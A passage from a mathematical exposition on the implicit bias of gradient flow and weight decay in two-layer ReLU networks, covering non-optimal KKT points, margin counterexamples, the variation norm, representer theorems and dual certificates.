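### A KKT point that is not optimal

When the neurons are balanced, half the squared norm of the network is Σⱼ |aⱼ| ‖wⱼ‖. In the two-point example, with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), this is √2 ≈ 1.41 for network A, which has one neuron along (1, 1)/√2, and 2 for network B, which has one neuron along each input.

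No network has a lower cost than A. For any w, the two values (w·x₁)₊ and (w·x₂)₊ add up to at most √2‖w‖, so a network's outputs at the two points add up to at most √2 times its cost. Those outputs must add up to at least 2, so the cost is at least √2.

B is still a KKT point because its first neuron, w₁ = (1, 0), is exactly at its activation threshold on the point (0, 1), where the conditions allow s₂₁ = 0. But moving w₁ slightly toward that point turns the neuron on there, which has a benefit that the first-order conditions do not capture. If the two neurons have aⱼwⱼ equal to (1 − ε, ε) and (ε, 1 − ε), both outputs remain 1 for every ε between 0 and 1. The objective falls from 2 at ε = 0 to 1.81 at ε = 0.1 and 1.41 at ε = 0.5, where both neurons point along (1, 1) and the network computes the same function as A. B is therefore not a local minimum.

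Gradient flow can nevertheless converge to it. Start a network of width two at w₁ = (1, −0.5) and w₂ = (−0.5, 1), with both output weights equal to 1, and train it on the exponential loss. The total loss is 0.74, which is already below the threshold of 1 in Lyu and Li's theorem. The first neuron is off for the second point and gets no gradient from it, so its second coordinate stays at −0.5 forever. Its first coordinate and its output weight grow together, both equal to some α with

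dα/dt = α exp(−α²)

and the second neuron does the same with the coordinates swapped. At time 1,245 the outputs have reached 10, and w₁ is (3.16, −0.5), which is 9° away from (1, 0). The angle goes to zero and the direction of the weights converges to that of B. The normalized margin rises from 0.222 toward 0.25 and never gets near A's 0.354.

Gradient flow goes to B whenever one neuron starts in the quadrant (+, −), the other starts in (−, +), and both output weights start positive. If all the weights are independent and symmetrically distributed, a start meets these conditions with probability 1/32. From a similar start with six neurons, gradient flow goes to the six-direction KKT point for four inputs.

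Now add a third neuron with w₃ = (0.707, 0.707) and a₃ = 1. It gets a gradient from both points, so its relative growth rate is √2 times that of the other two, and α stays equal to a₃ to the power 0.707. The first two neurons' share of the squared norm goes to zero, and the limit is A. But when a₃ reaches 10, α is still 5.1 and the first two neurons hold a third of the squared norm, although the loss is already about 10⁻⁴². In any run of realistic length, someone counting directions would find three, while the theorem gives one in the limit.

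A wider network still has all the KKT points of a narrower one. Added neurons with zero weights satisfy both equations trivially, and both still hold when a neuron is split into scaled copies. *Embedding principle of homogeneous neural network for classification problem* (2025) generalizes this splitting to a map from the KKT points of one homogeneous network to those of another. Extra width therefore cannot remove a bad KKT point and can at most make convergence to it less likely.

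### When the limit is a true maximum of the margin

Vardi, Shamir and Srebro asked for which architectures the limit of gradient flow is a global optimum of the margin problem, a local optimum or neither. Their main counterexample for ReLU networks has two hidden neurons and the inputs (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both with label +1. The first neuron starts active on both inputs with a positive output weight. The second starts inactive on both, so it never gets a gradient and its share of the norm goes to zero. The first ends up pointing along w₁ = (0, 2) with a₁ = 2, for a squared norm of 8.

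This is not a local optimum, because using the second neuron lowers the norm. Changing w₁ to (0.05, 1.8) and setting w₂ = (−0.447, 0) and a₂ = 0.447 keeps both outputs at 1 and reduces the squared norm to 7.64. Two neurons, one along each input, have a squared norm of 3.88. The gap between the one-neuron and two-neuron solutions grows without bound as the inputs approach opposite directions. With inputs (±1, 0.01), the squared norms are 200 for one neuron and about 4 for two.

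A network that fails to reach the maximum margin can have too few directions or too many. The limit in this counterexample has one direction while the better network has two, and the limit B in the two-point example has two while the better network has one.

The counterexample still holds after small changes to the inputs and occurs with positive probability under standard random starts. For the inputs with ¼, that probability is only about 0.6%, because a neuron is on for both inputs, or off for both, only when its weights lie in one of two narrow cones. A wide network would almost certainly include neurons that start on for just one input. These grow about twice as fast as the upward neuron and should eventually take over, as the third neuron did above. Width helps less in high dimensions, because covering all directions takes an impractical number of neurons, as Ji and Telgarsky's bound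 showed.

Vardi and colleagues obtained better guarantees under two extra assumptions about the limiting network. The weaker is that no hidden neuron has zero input weights, and the stronger is that wⱼ·xᵢ is non-zero for every neuron and training point.

| Two-layer network | No extra assumption | No zero neurons | No wⱼ·xᵢ equal to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, fully connected | global | global | global |
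| Linear, some connections missing | may not be local | global | global |
| ReLU, with or without missing connections | may not be local | may not be local | local, may not be global |
| Linear or ReLU, shared weights (convolutional) | may not be local | may not be local | may not be local |

The guarantee for ReLU networks in the last column follows from the neuron equations. If no data point is at a neuron's threshold, every network close enough to the limit has the same activation patterns. For fixed patterns, the outputs are linear in the products uⱼ = aⱼwⱼ, and the problem is to minimize Σⱼ ‖uⱼ‖ under linear constraints. This problem is convex, so its KKT points are global minima. Because |aⱼ| = ‖wⱼ‖, the limit is a KKT point of the convex problem as well as the original one. It therefore has the least norm among all networks that satisfy the constraints and share its activation patterns,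 including those close to it.

A network with other activation patterns can still have a smaller norm. Vardi and colleagues add the input (0, −1), also with label +1, to the two inputs of the counterexample, and start one neuron pointing up and the other pointing down. The limit is a local optimum with squared norm 10, and no input lies at a neuron's threshold there. Another arrangement of two neurons fits the three inputs with squared norm 5.14.

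The assumption about thresholds also excludes cases that arise naturally. Both neurons of B are at a threshold in the limit, although at every finite time they are strictly off for the other point. In another of Vardi and colleagues' examples, the inputs are (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), all with label +1, and gradient flow keeps one neuron along each input. All four neurons have non-zero weights, but the limit is not a local optimum. Its squared norm is 8, while two neurons along (1, 1) and (−1, −1) can achieve the same margin with a squared norm of 5.66.

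Their positive result for fully connected linear networks holds at any depth. But in networks with three or more layers and missing connections, the limit may not be a local optimum even if every neuron has non-zero input.

### Nearly perpendicular inputs

The neuron equations are much more informative when the data leave each neuron only one possible pattern. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*, found such a case. Their network uses the leaky ReLU, which equals z for positive z and γz for negative z, with γ between 0 and 1. They train only the input weights and hold the output weights at ±1/√m, where m is the width. There are no biases. The inputs must be nearly perpendicular to one another:

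minᵢ ‖xᵢ‖² ≥ (3R²n/γ³) · max |xᵢ·xₖ| over i ≠ k

Here R is the ratio of the largest input norm to the smallest. Under this condition, every KKT point of the margin problem has only two distinct neurons, one shared by all neurons with positive output weights and the other by all neurons with negative output weights.

The proof first shows that all the multipliers lie strictly between 1/(2R²ₘₐₓ) and 3/(2γ²R²ₘᵢₙ), where Rₘₐₓ and Rₘᵢₙ are the lengths of the longest and shortest inputs. By the equation for wⱼ, the inner product of wⱼ with a training point xₖ is aⱼ times a sum with one term for each training point. The term from xₖ itself has absolute value greater than γ/(2R²), and the other terms together have absolute value less than γ/(2R²) because the points are nearly perpendicular. So wⱼ·xₖ has the sign of aⱼyₖ, which means that every positive neuron is on for exactly the points with positive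 labels. The positive neurons therefore have identical sums in their equations and, since their output weights are equal, identical input weights. The same argument shows that the negative neurons are identical to one another.

Frei and colleagues also showed that this KKT point is unique and is the global optimum, and gradient flow converges to it in direction from any starting point. Every training point has a positive multiplier, so each of the two distinct neurons is a weighted combination of all the training inputs. The decision boundary is linear because the leaky ReLU is strictly increasing, so the network's output is positive exactly when the combined input to the positive neurons exceeds that to the negative ones, and both are linear in x.

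The condition is very strict. With γ = 0.5 and 100 inputs of equal length, the squared length must be at least 2,400 times the largest inner product. For inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution, that takes roughly 90 million dimensions. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the neurons may well merge in lower dimensions too.

A network with two distinct neurons can also be a poor classifier. Frei and colleagues consider data in four clusters, centred on ±μ₁ and ±μ₂, and label each cluster by which of two perpendicular axes it lies on. Any linear classifier gets half of new inputs wrong. In high enough dimensions, the training inputs meet the condition and the limit of gradient flow has a linear boundary, so its error is 50% whatever the starting weights.

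Ordinary ReLU neurons behave differently, since a neuron that is off for a point gets no gradient from it. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks* (Kou, Chen and Gu, 2023) analyses both kinds of neuron under gradient descent with finite steps, small random starting weights and fixed output weights. It assumes a similar condition on the inputs, with an unspecified constant. Its results concern the stable rank of the matrix of input weights, which is the sum of the matrix's squared entries divided by the square of its largest singular value. The stable rank equals 1 when all the neurons' input weight vectors lie along one line, and never exceeds the ordinary rank.

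For leaky ReLU networks, Kou and colleagues proved that the stable rank converges to 1 separately for the positive and the negative neurons. Every neuron's length grows like log t, so in the limit the neurons in each group share one direction. This agrees with Frei and colleagues' theorem, though the stable rank approaches 1 only at a rate of 1/log t. For ReLU networks, the stable rank stays below a constant that does not depend on the width, and on exactly perpendicular inputs it converges to about 2. In both cases, all the training points end up with the same normalized margin. Kou and colleagues could show that the limit is a KKT point only by assuming that the direction of the weights converges.

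A bound on a ReLU network's stable rank does not limit its effective width, because a network with a stable rank of 2 can have neurons pointing in many more than two directions. When the inputs are exactly perpendicular, whether a positive neuron is on or off for a positively labelled point does not change during training. Its final direction therefore depends on the random subset of these points for which it starts on. With 20 such points there are about a million subsets, so 1,000 positive neurons end up with almost 1,000 different directions. These directions share a large common component, the sum of all the positively labelled inputs, which keeps the stable rank low.

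This variety arises partly because the output weights are assumed fixed. If they are trained too, the vector g for every pattern in use must have length one. When the inputs are perpendicular and the multipliers positive, a neuron that is on for only a subset of another neuron's points has a shorter g, so the two cannot both be in use.

When inputs are nearly perpendicular, regression also ends close to the least-norm solution, but not exactly at it. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies ReLU models with one or two neurons, trained on the squared loss with random high-dimensional inputs. If the inputs have d independent coordinates, each with unit variance, the distance between the gradient descent result and the least-norm solution is of order √(n/d). An earlier result, which the paper cites, shows that the two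 agree exactly when the inputs are exactly perpendicular.

Frei and colleagues also proved that, for a smooth version of the leaky ReLU and small enough starting weights, a single step of gradient descent brings the stable rank below a constant that does not depend on the width, the dimension or the number of examples, and that it stays there. They then trained ReLU networks with 512 neurons and biases on the CIFAR-10 images, which do not meet the condition on the inputs. With the default starting weights of the TensorFlow library, the stable rank never fell below 74 in a million steps. With starting weights 50 times smaller, it dropped quickly to 3.25 and rose above 10 only when the network began to overfit. The training and test accuracies were nearly the same in both runs.

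## The variation norm as a measure of weight size in function space

Network B in the two-point example meets the first-order conditions of the margin problem but does not solve it. This can happen because the problem is not convex in the network's parameters. The problem becomes convex if we describe the network by how much weight it places on each neuron direction instead of listing its neurons. The smallest total weight that can represent a function also measures the function's size, whichever network computes it.

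### From a list of neurons to a weight distribution

As before, w includes the bias as the weight of a constant input. Let v = w/‖w‖ be the neuron's direction. Since the ReLU is homogeneous,

a (w·x)₊ = a‖w‖ (v·x)₊

so every neuron is a unit-length neuron v multiplied by a coefficient c = a‖w‖. We can describe a network by placing the weight cⱼ at the point vⱼ on the sphere of all unit vectors. The result is a weight distribution μ, which mathematicians call a signed measure because the weights may be negative. Its total weight |μ| is the sum of the absolute values.

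In the six-neuron table of the first section, neurons 1 and 2 put a weight of 1 + 4 = 5 on the direction (1, 0), neurons 3 and 4 put 4.24 on (0.71, −0.71), and neuron 5 puts 1 on (−1, 0), for a total of 10.24. The distribution has weight on three directions, so the effective width is three, but it doesn't show how many neurons share each direction.

Bach (2014), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, also allows weight that spreads continuously over the sphere:

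f(x) = ∫ (v·x)₊ dμ(v)

If the weight sits on finitely many directions, μ is atomic and f is an ordinary finite network. Otherwise f is an infinitely wide one. Several distributions can give the same function. On the real line, x equals (x)₊ − (−x)₊, with total weight 2, but it also equals (x + 1)₊ − (−x − 1)₊ − 1, with total weight 3.83. The variation norm, or F1 norm, is the least total weight that reproduces the function:

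‖f‖_F1 = min |μ| over all μ with f(x) = ∫ (v·x)₊ dμ(v)

The function x has norm 2 on the whole line. If only inputs between −1 and 1 matter, ½(x + 1)₊ − ½(1 − x)₊ equals x, and its total weight is only 1.41. The norm therefore depends on the set of inputs on which the network must match the function.

Minimizing a convex loss plus a multiple of |μ| is a convex problem, because the output at any input is linear in μ and the total weight of an average is at most the average of the total weights. Averaging parameters can change the output even when two networks compute the same function. Network A has w = (1, 1) and a = 1, and a network with w = (¼, ¼) and a = 4 computes the same function. Averaging their parameters gives w = (0.625, 0.625) and a = 2.5, which outputs 1.56 on the training points instead of 1. Both networks have the same weight distribution, with 1.41 on (0.71, 0.71), so averaging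 the distributions leaves the function unchanged.

### Weight decay as an absolute-value penalty

Weight decay penalizes the squares of the weights, not |a|‖w‖. The two are related by

(a² + ‖w‖²)/2 − |a|‖w‖ = (|a| − ‖w‖)²/2 ≥ 0

We can always close this gap without changing the function, by multiplying w and b by some c > 0 and dividing a by c. The neuron with a = 2, w = (3, −1) and b = 1 has ‖(w, b)‖ = 3.32, so half its squared norm is 7.5, while |a|‖(w, b)‖ is 6.63. Rescaling it so that |a| and ‖(w, b)‖ are both 2.58 lowers half the squared norm to 6.63, the minimum over all rescalings. So among all networks that compute a given function, the minimum of ½‖θ‖² equals the minimum of Σⱼ |aⱼ|‖(wⱼ, bⱼ)‖.

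*In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014) used this argument to show that weight decay on both layers is equivalent to an absolute-value penalty on the output layer of a network with unit-length hidden neurons. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, repeated the proof for networks whose biases carry no penalty. According to Parhi and Nowak (2023), in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*, an early version appeared in 1998 but became well known only after its rediscovery in 2015. For a network of sufficient width,

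min over θ of L(f_θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² = min over f of L(f) + λ‖f‖_F1

According to *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, a network is wide enough if it has more hidden neurons than training points, because some optimal solution needs no more neurons than there are training points (the next section proves this).

The equation compares global minima, but the left-hand problem is non-convex, so gradient descent is not guaranteed to find its minimum. Weight decay does drive the weights toward the balance |a| = ‖w‖, whatever the loss. Under gradient flow, the difference ‖w‖² − a² stays constant without the penalty and shrinks like e^(−2λt) with it. With λ = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1, a difference of 8 falls to 0.01 in about 3,300 steps.

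On inputs in the unit ball, Yang and Zhou (2023), in *Nonparametric Regression Using Over-parameterized Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, could not determine whether an infinitely wide network can compute a finite network's function with a smaller total weight than any finite network can. They did prove that if N neurons can compute a function, N neurons can do so with at most three times the least total weight of any finite network that computes it. The open question does not affect training, which constrains the function only at finitely many points.

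The derivation depends on homogeneity. With tanh or GELU neurons, tripling the input weights does not triple the neuron's output, so we cannot move scale from one layer to the other without changing the function. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *On Generalized Barron Spaces for Shallow Neural Networks*, warn that a norm based only on parameter sizes may degenerate for such activations, and instead weight the parameters by a function chosen to suit the activation.

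### The lasso, and where the parallel stops

The lasso is linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and it is popular because it sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Ridge regression, which penalizes the sum of their squares, only shrinks them. Weight decay also penalizes the sum of squared weights, but it affects the neurons of a two-layer network the way the lasso affects coefficients, favoring solutions that use few of them.

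Suppose the only training input is x = 1, with target z, loss ½(f(1) − z)² and λ = 0.5. A linear model f(x) = cx with the penalty (λ/2)c² has its minimum at c = z/(1 + λ). For a single neuron a(wx)₊ with the penalty (λ/2)(a² + w²), the smallest penalty for a given coefficient c = aw is λ|c|, so for positive z the minimum is at c = max(z − λ, 0). When z = 0.3, the linear model's coefficient is 0.2 and the neuron's is 0. When z = 2, they are 1.33 and 1.5. The absolute-value penalty sets small coefficients to zero and reduces larger ones by λ.

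Gradient flow does not reach zero in finite time. For z = 0.3 and a = w = s, it gives ds/dt = −s(s² + 0.2), so the neuron shrinks exponentially but never vanishes. This is another reason why counts of active neurons in experiments need a cut-off.

The lasso chooses from a fixed, finite list of candidates. Here the candidates are all the unit vectors, and training changes the neurons' directions as well as their coefficients. Many candidates are also nearly interchangeable. If two directions are 1° apart, the neurons' outputs differ by at most 0.0175 times the length of the input. The usual guarantees that the lasso picks the right candidates require that the candidates not be too alike, so those guarantees do not carry over automatically.

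The problem is convex but can still be hard to solve. Bach describes an algorithm that builds the network one neuron at a time. At each step it adds the unit neuron v that maximizes |Σᵢ gᵢ (v·xᵢ)₊|, where gᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output at xᵢ. For a smooth loss, the error after t steps is at most a constant divided by t. But finding the best neuron at each step is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time.

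Network B shows how this search differs from ordinary training. If we replace gᵢ with B's multipliers, both 1, the sum is 1 for each of B's two neurons and 1.41 for the direction (0.71, 0.71), so the algorithm would add that direction at once. Gradient flow can only move existing neurons, and in the run that ended at B, neither neuron ever responded to both points.

### Why the kernel norm spreads weight out

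Suppose that we draw the hidden neurons at random, fix them and train only the output weights with a squared penalty. In the limit of many neurons, this is a kernel method, which makes predictions from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. To define the corresponding norm, Bach fixes a probability distribution τ over the unit neurons, for example the uniform one, and gives each neuron a coefficient p(v):

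f(x) = ∫ p(v) (v·x)₊ dτ(v)

The F2 norm, or kernel norm, of f is the smallest value of (∫ p(v)² dτ(v))^(1/2) over all p that give f. The variation norm uses ∫ |p(v)| dτ(v) instead, and also allows weight distributions that have no density p with respect to τ.

The two measures differ when we concentrate a total weight of 1 on a small share ε of the directions. The coefficient there is then 1/ε, so ∫ |p| dτ is 1 whatever ε is, while ∫ p² dτ is (1/ε²) · ε = 1/ε. The kernel measure is the square root of this second integral, so it is 10 when the weight is on 1% of the directions and 100 when it is on 0.01%. A single neuron is the limit ε → 0. Its variation norm is at most 1, but Bach notes that its F2 norm is in general infinite.

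We can compute both solutions in the two-point example. The sum s(v) = (v·x₁)₊ + (v·x₂)₊ is the total response of a neuron with weights v to the two training points.

| | Least F1 norm | Least F2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Where the weight goes | all on the direction with the largest s(v) | on every direction, in proportion to s(v) |
| Share of the circle in use | one direction | three quarters |
| Total weight | 1.41 | 1.93 |
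| Output at (1, −1) | 0 | 0.86 |

The F1 solution is network A. The F2 solution has p(v) = 3.03 s(v), so it gives some weight to every neuron that responds to at least one training point.

Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* that no kernel has a norm equal to their version of the variation norm, in which biases are free. This difference also affects how much data a method needs. In *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, Parhi and Nowak (2021) studied how well a function of finite variation norm in d dimensions can be estimated from N noisy samples. The mean-squared error of the best two-layer network with weight decay falls like N^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)), up to logarithmic factors. For kernel methods and all other methods that are linear in the data, the worst-case error cannot fall faster than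 N^(−3/(d+3)). At these rates in ten dimensions, cutting the error tenfold takes about 60 times as much data for the network and over 20,000 times as much for the linear methods. This advantage assumes that training reaches a global minimum and that a few neurons, or neurons with modest total weight, can describe the target.

### One maximum-margin problem in two forms

The largest margin under the variation norm is

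γ₁ = max over ‖f‖_F1 ≤ 1 of minᵢ yᵢ f(xᵢ)

For any network, ‖f‖_F1 ≤ Σⱼ |aⱼ|‖wⱼ‖ ≤ ½‖θ‖², so its smallest yᵢ f(xᵢ) is at most ½‖θ‖² γ₁ and its normalized margin is at most γ₁/2. We can attain this bound with a weight distribution that achieves γ₁ with total weight 1 and has no more directions than the network has neurons. Each weight c at v becomes a neuron with w = √|c| v and output weight a = sign(c)√|c|. This network has ‖θ‖² = 2 and margin γ₁. The best normalized margin in parameter space is therefore γ₁/2, and the same functions attain both maxima, up to scale.

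In the two-point example, γ₁ is 0.707 and the best normalized margin is 0.354, the value for the balanced version of A. The factor of 2 between them comes only from how we measure weight size. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* (Chizat and Bach, 2020) scales each neuron's input and output weights together to length one, and notes that the resulting norm equals Bach's up to a factor of 2.

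This equivalence concerns the best network, while Lyu and Li's theorem guarantees only a KKT point. Explicit weight decay leads to the maximum margin more directly. If λ is small, the network that minimizes the total objective has a large norm, and its loss is roughly exp(−γ̄‖θ‖²), where γ̄ is the normalized margin. At a given norm, a larger margin means a much smaller loss, so the minimizer's margin approaches the maximum as λ goes to zero. *Regularization Matters* (2018) tested this on two-layer networks with one-dimensional input and a penalty on all weights, including biases. As λ decreased, the trained network's margin approached that of an approximate solution of the variation-norm problem, and at λ ≈ 2⁻¹⁴ the two functions were nearly identical.

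### Counting changes of slope

For one-dimensional inputs, we can read the norm off the graph of the function f. If biases carry no penalty, every unit neuron is (x − t)₊ or (t − x)₊ for some kink position t, and a neuron with coefficient c changes the slope of f by c at t. The total weight is therefore at least the total absolute change in slope, ∫ |f″(x)| dx, where each kink contributes the size of its jump in slope.

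The slopes at the two ends give another lower bound. Far to the right only the neurons (x − t)₊ are on, and far to the left only the neurons (t − x)₊, whose slope is −c. The sum f′(−∞) + f′(∞) is thus the total coefficient of the right-facing neurons minus that of the left-facing ones, and its absolute value cannot exceed the total weight. Savarese and colleagues proved that the larger of the two bounds is the exact norm:

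max( ∫ |f″(x)| dx , |f′(−∞) + f′(∞)| )

The bound is attainable because we can divide the weight at a kink between a right-facing and a left-facing neuron without changing the total weight, and this changes f only by a linear function. The six-neuron network has slopes −1, 5 and 8. The changes of slope add up to 9 and the two end slopes add up to 7, so the norm is the larger of the two, 9.

With the biases included in the norm, the total was 10.24. Including them defines a different norm, because a unit neuron with its kink at t then has an input weight of only 1/√(1 + t²). A change of slope at t therefore adds √(1 + t²) times as much to the norm as the same change at the origin.

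| Function on the line | Biases free | Biases counted |
|---|---|---|
| (x)₊ | 1 | 1 |
| x | 2 | 2 |
| (x − 10)₊ | 1 | 10.05 |
| the constant 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5(x)₊ + 3(x − 1)₊ + (−x)₊ | 9 | 10.24 |

Strictly speaking, the version with free biases is only a seminorm, since it gives non-zero constants a size of zero.

When the norm leaves out the biases, a small norm does not by itself mean few neurons. Raising the slope from 0 to 2 adds 2 to the norm whether the function has one kink of size 2 or two hundred kinks of size 0.01. Savarese and colleagues fitted ten points with networks of 20 and 100 hidden neurons, using the squared loss and weight decay with λ = 10⁻⁵. Both networks reached the minimum norm of 4.35 but computed different functions, because one can bend gradually where the other bends abruptly. Joining neighbouring points by straight lines, with suitable slopes at the ends, also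 attains the minimum. Counting the biases in the norm favours functions with few neurons, as *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity* (2023) argues and the exact solutions for one-dimensional inputs show.

### More than one input

In higher dimensions, the norm is not the sum of the sizes of all the second derivatives of f, as one might guess. Savarese and colleagues showed this with a bump-shaped function built from neurons of positive total weight. Any such sum, normalized to fit the one-dimensional case, is zero for this function.

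Ongie and colleagues found the right description, with free biases and one extra linear unit that also carries no penalty. They use the Radon transform, on which computed tomography relies to reconstruct images. For each unit vector v and offset t, it gives the integral of f over the hyperplane v·x = t, written Rf(v, t). Roughly speaking, the norm is

∫ |∂ₜ^(d+1) Rf(v, t)| dv dt

up to a constant, where d is the number of inputs. With one input the hyperplane is a single point, and the formula reduces to the total change of slope. With more inputs, two of the d + 1 derivatives turn each neuron into a spike, as before, and the other d − 1 undo the smoothing that comes from integrating over hyperplanes. The formula is rigorous for odd d and sufficiently smooth functions, and Ongie and colleagues extend it to all other cases by a duality argument. In their 2021 paper, Parhi and Nowak give the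 value for a finite network as Σⱼ |aⱼ|‖wⱼ‖, with biases left out of ‖wⱼ‖, provided that no two neurons share a kink.

Some simple functions have infinite norm. On the line, a tent that rises with slope 1, falls with slope −1 and is zero elsewhere has norm 4, because its slope changes by 1, 2 and 1. But in two or more dimensions, Ongie and colleagues proved that a general piecewise linear function that vanishes outside a bounded region has infinite norm. The folds of a pyramid, for example, stop at its base, while a neuron's kink runs along an entire hyperplane. Ongie and colleagues also give a function of two inputs that a network with two hidden layers can compute with a small norm, but that no two-layer network of bounded norm can compute, however wide.

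## When a least-norm solution has finitely many neurons

The variation norm lets weight spread continuously over infinitely many directions, but training data constrain a function at only finitely many points. With n training points, some least-norm solution has at most n neurons, whatever the input dimension. If the norm includes the biases, every least-norm solution has finitely many neurons. The proof of this second result also gives a test that separates global optima from other KKT points. Neurons that share a direction count as one throughout this section, so all neuron counts are effective widths.

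### Why n neurons are enough

As before, any bias is the weight of a constant input. On the n training inputs, the unit neuron with direction v produces the outputs

φ(v) = ((v·x₁)₊, …, (v·xₙ)₊)

which we can treat as a point in n-dimensional space. A network with coefficients cⱼ fits the targets y = (y₁, …, yₙ) if Σⱼ cⱼφ(vⱼ) = y, and its cost is the total weight Σⱼ |cⱼ|.

Suppose a least-norm network has more than n neurons. Any n + 1 vectors in n-dimensional space are linearly dependent, so there are numbers tⱼ, not all zero, with Σⱼ tⱼφ(vⱼ) = 0. Replacing each cⱼ with cⱼ + s tⱼ leaves every training output unchanged. As long as no coefficient changes sign, the total weight is a linear function of s with a minimum at s = 0, so it must be constant. The network therefore stays least-norm as we move s away from 0 until one coefficient reaches zero, which removes its neuron. We repeat this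 until the remaining vectors φ(vⱼ) are linearly independent, which leaves at most n of them.

Vardi, Shamir and Srebro's four inputs (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), all with label +1, illustrate the procedure. A network with coefficient 0.71 on each of the four diagonal directions (±1, ±1)/√2 outputs 1 on every input and has total weight 2.83. The two neurons along (1, 1) and (−1, −1) together give the same training outputs as the two along (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so we can shift weight from one pair to the other without changing the total. Removing one pair this way leaves two neurons with coefficients of 1.41. The networks that we cannot prune further are the extreme points of the set of solutions, which are the solutions that are not averages of two others. The four-neuron network is the average of the two possible two-neuron networks.

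Pruning has to start from a finite network, and Carathéodory's theorem shows that one exists. The training outputs that a total weight of at most 1 can produce form a set K, which is the convex hull of the points φ(v) and −φ(v). If R is the least norm that fits y, then y/R lies on the boundary of K, because otherwise a total weight below R would be enough. Some hyperplane through y/R therefore has all of K on one side. Since y/R is a weighted average of points φ(v) and −φ(v), every point in the average lies on that hyperplane, which has dimension n − 1. By Carathéodory's theorem, an average of points in a space of dimension m needs at most m + 1 of them, so n neurons are enough.

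Such results are called representer theorems. Rosset and colleagues proved one in 2007 for absolute-value penalties with infinitely many candidate features. De Dios and Bruna (2020), in *On Sparsity in Overparametrised Shallow ReLU Networks*, credit the version for neural networks to Bach and to Boyer and colleagues (2019), and cite related work from as early as 1948. Parhi and Nowak proved a version for free biases in 2021. The argument depends little on the exact norm. Li, Shi and Zhou (2026), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation in Weighted Variation Spaces*, state the same bound for a norm that penalizes neurons less when they are active on only a small part of the input region.

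One consequence is that a network of width n can already reach the smallest norm available to an infinitely wide one.

### The dual certificate

The hyperplane in the last proof also shows where the neurons of a least-norm solution can lie. Let p = (p₁, …, pₙ) be the vector perpendicular to it, scaled so that the hyperplane consists of the points u with p·u = 1. Since K contains both φ(v) and −φ(v) and lies on one side, p·φ(v) is between −1 and 1 for every direction v. Written out, this quantity is

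η(v) = Σᵢ pᵢ (v·xᵢ)₊

and the function η is called the dual certificate. For any network that fits the data,

Σᵢ pᵢyᵢ = Σⱼ cⱼη(vⱼ) ≤ Σⱼ |cⱼ|

so Σᵢ pᵢyᵢ is a lower bound on the cost of every fit. A least-norm solution attains the bound, which is possible only if all its positive neurons lie where η = 1 and all its negative neurons lie where η = −1. The same p works for every least-norm solution, so they all choose their neurons from the same set of directions.

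In the two-point example, with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) and both labels +1, we can take p = (0.71, 0.71). This gives η(v) = 0.71 ((v₁)₊ + (v₂)₊), which reaches 1 only at v = (0.71, 0.71) and never reaches −1. The lower bound is 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41, which is the norm of network A. Network A is therefore the only least-norm solution.

If the second label is −1 instead, one neuron can no longer fit the data, because its outputs all have the same sign. With p = (1, −1), the certificate is η(v) = (v₁)₊ − (v₂)₊, which reaches 1 only at (1, 0) and −1 only at (0, 1). The least-norm solution therefore has a coefficient of 1 on (1, 0) and −1 on (0, 1), for a total weight of 2. This is network B with the sign of one output weight flipped, so the directions that were suboptimal for equal labels are optimal for opposite ones. The example also shows that two data points can require two neurons.

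With weight decay, we can read the certificate off the training errors. For the loss ½Σᵢ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² plus λ times the total weight, the optimality conditions give

pᵢ = (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) / λ

When λ = 0.1 and both labels are +1, the optimal coefficient in the two-point example falls from 1.41 to 1.31, and both outputs are 0.93. Dividing the errors of 0.071 by 0.1 gives p = (0.71, 0.71) again. For a trained network, we can compute η from the errors in the same way and check whether |η| exceeds 1 in any direction. If it does, the network is not at a global minimum.

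### Why every solution is finite

Each training input divides the neuron directions into those for which the neuron is on and those for which it is off. All the inputs together cut the sphere of directions into regions, one for each activation pattern. Within a region, the terms of η for the inputs that are off vanish and the others are linear, so

η(v) = z·v, with z = Σᵢ pᵢxᵢ over the inputs that are on

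A linear function on a sphere has a single maximum, at z/‖z‖, and a single minimum at the opposite point, which cannot lie in the same region. Since η stays between −1 and 1, it can equal 1 or −1 at most once inside each region. Del Grande, Brune and Carioni (2026), in *A Dual Certificate Approach to Sparsity in Infinite-Width Shallow Neural Networks*, apply the same argument to the boundaries, where some inputs are exactly at the neuron's threshold. For each of the n inputs, the neuron can be on, off or at its threshold, which gives at most 3ⁿ combinations, so every least-norm solution has finitely many neurons.

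De Dios and Bruna reach the same conclusion by merging neurons. If two neurons with positive output weights have the same activation pattern, we can replace them with one whose weight vector is the sum of theirs. The outputs on the training data do not change, and by the triangle inequality the network's norm falls unless the two weight vectors already had the same direction. In the two-point example, merging B's two neurons gives network A. The function changes away from the training data, so merging relies on the network having to match its targets at only finitely many points.

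Their statement that each region, including its boundary, holds at most one neuron is slightly too strong. A region can hold one positive and one negative neuron on its boundary. With opposite labels, for example, the neurons (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on the boundary of the region where both inputs are on, and we cannot merge them because their output weights have opposite signs. The bound on the total number of neurons still holds. There are never more neurons than regions, because a neuron on a boundary belongs to at least two regions and a region with a neuron in its interior contains no other.

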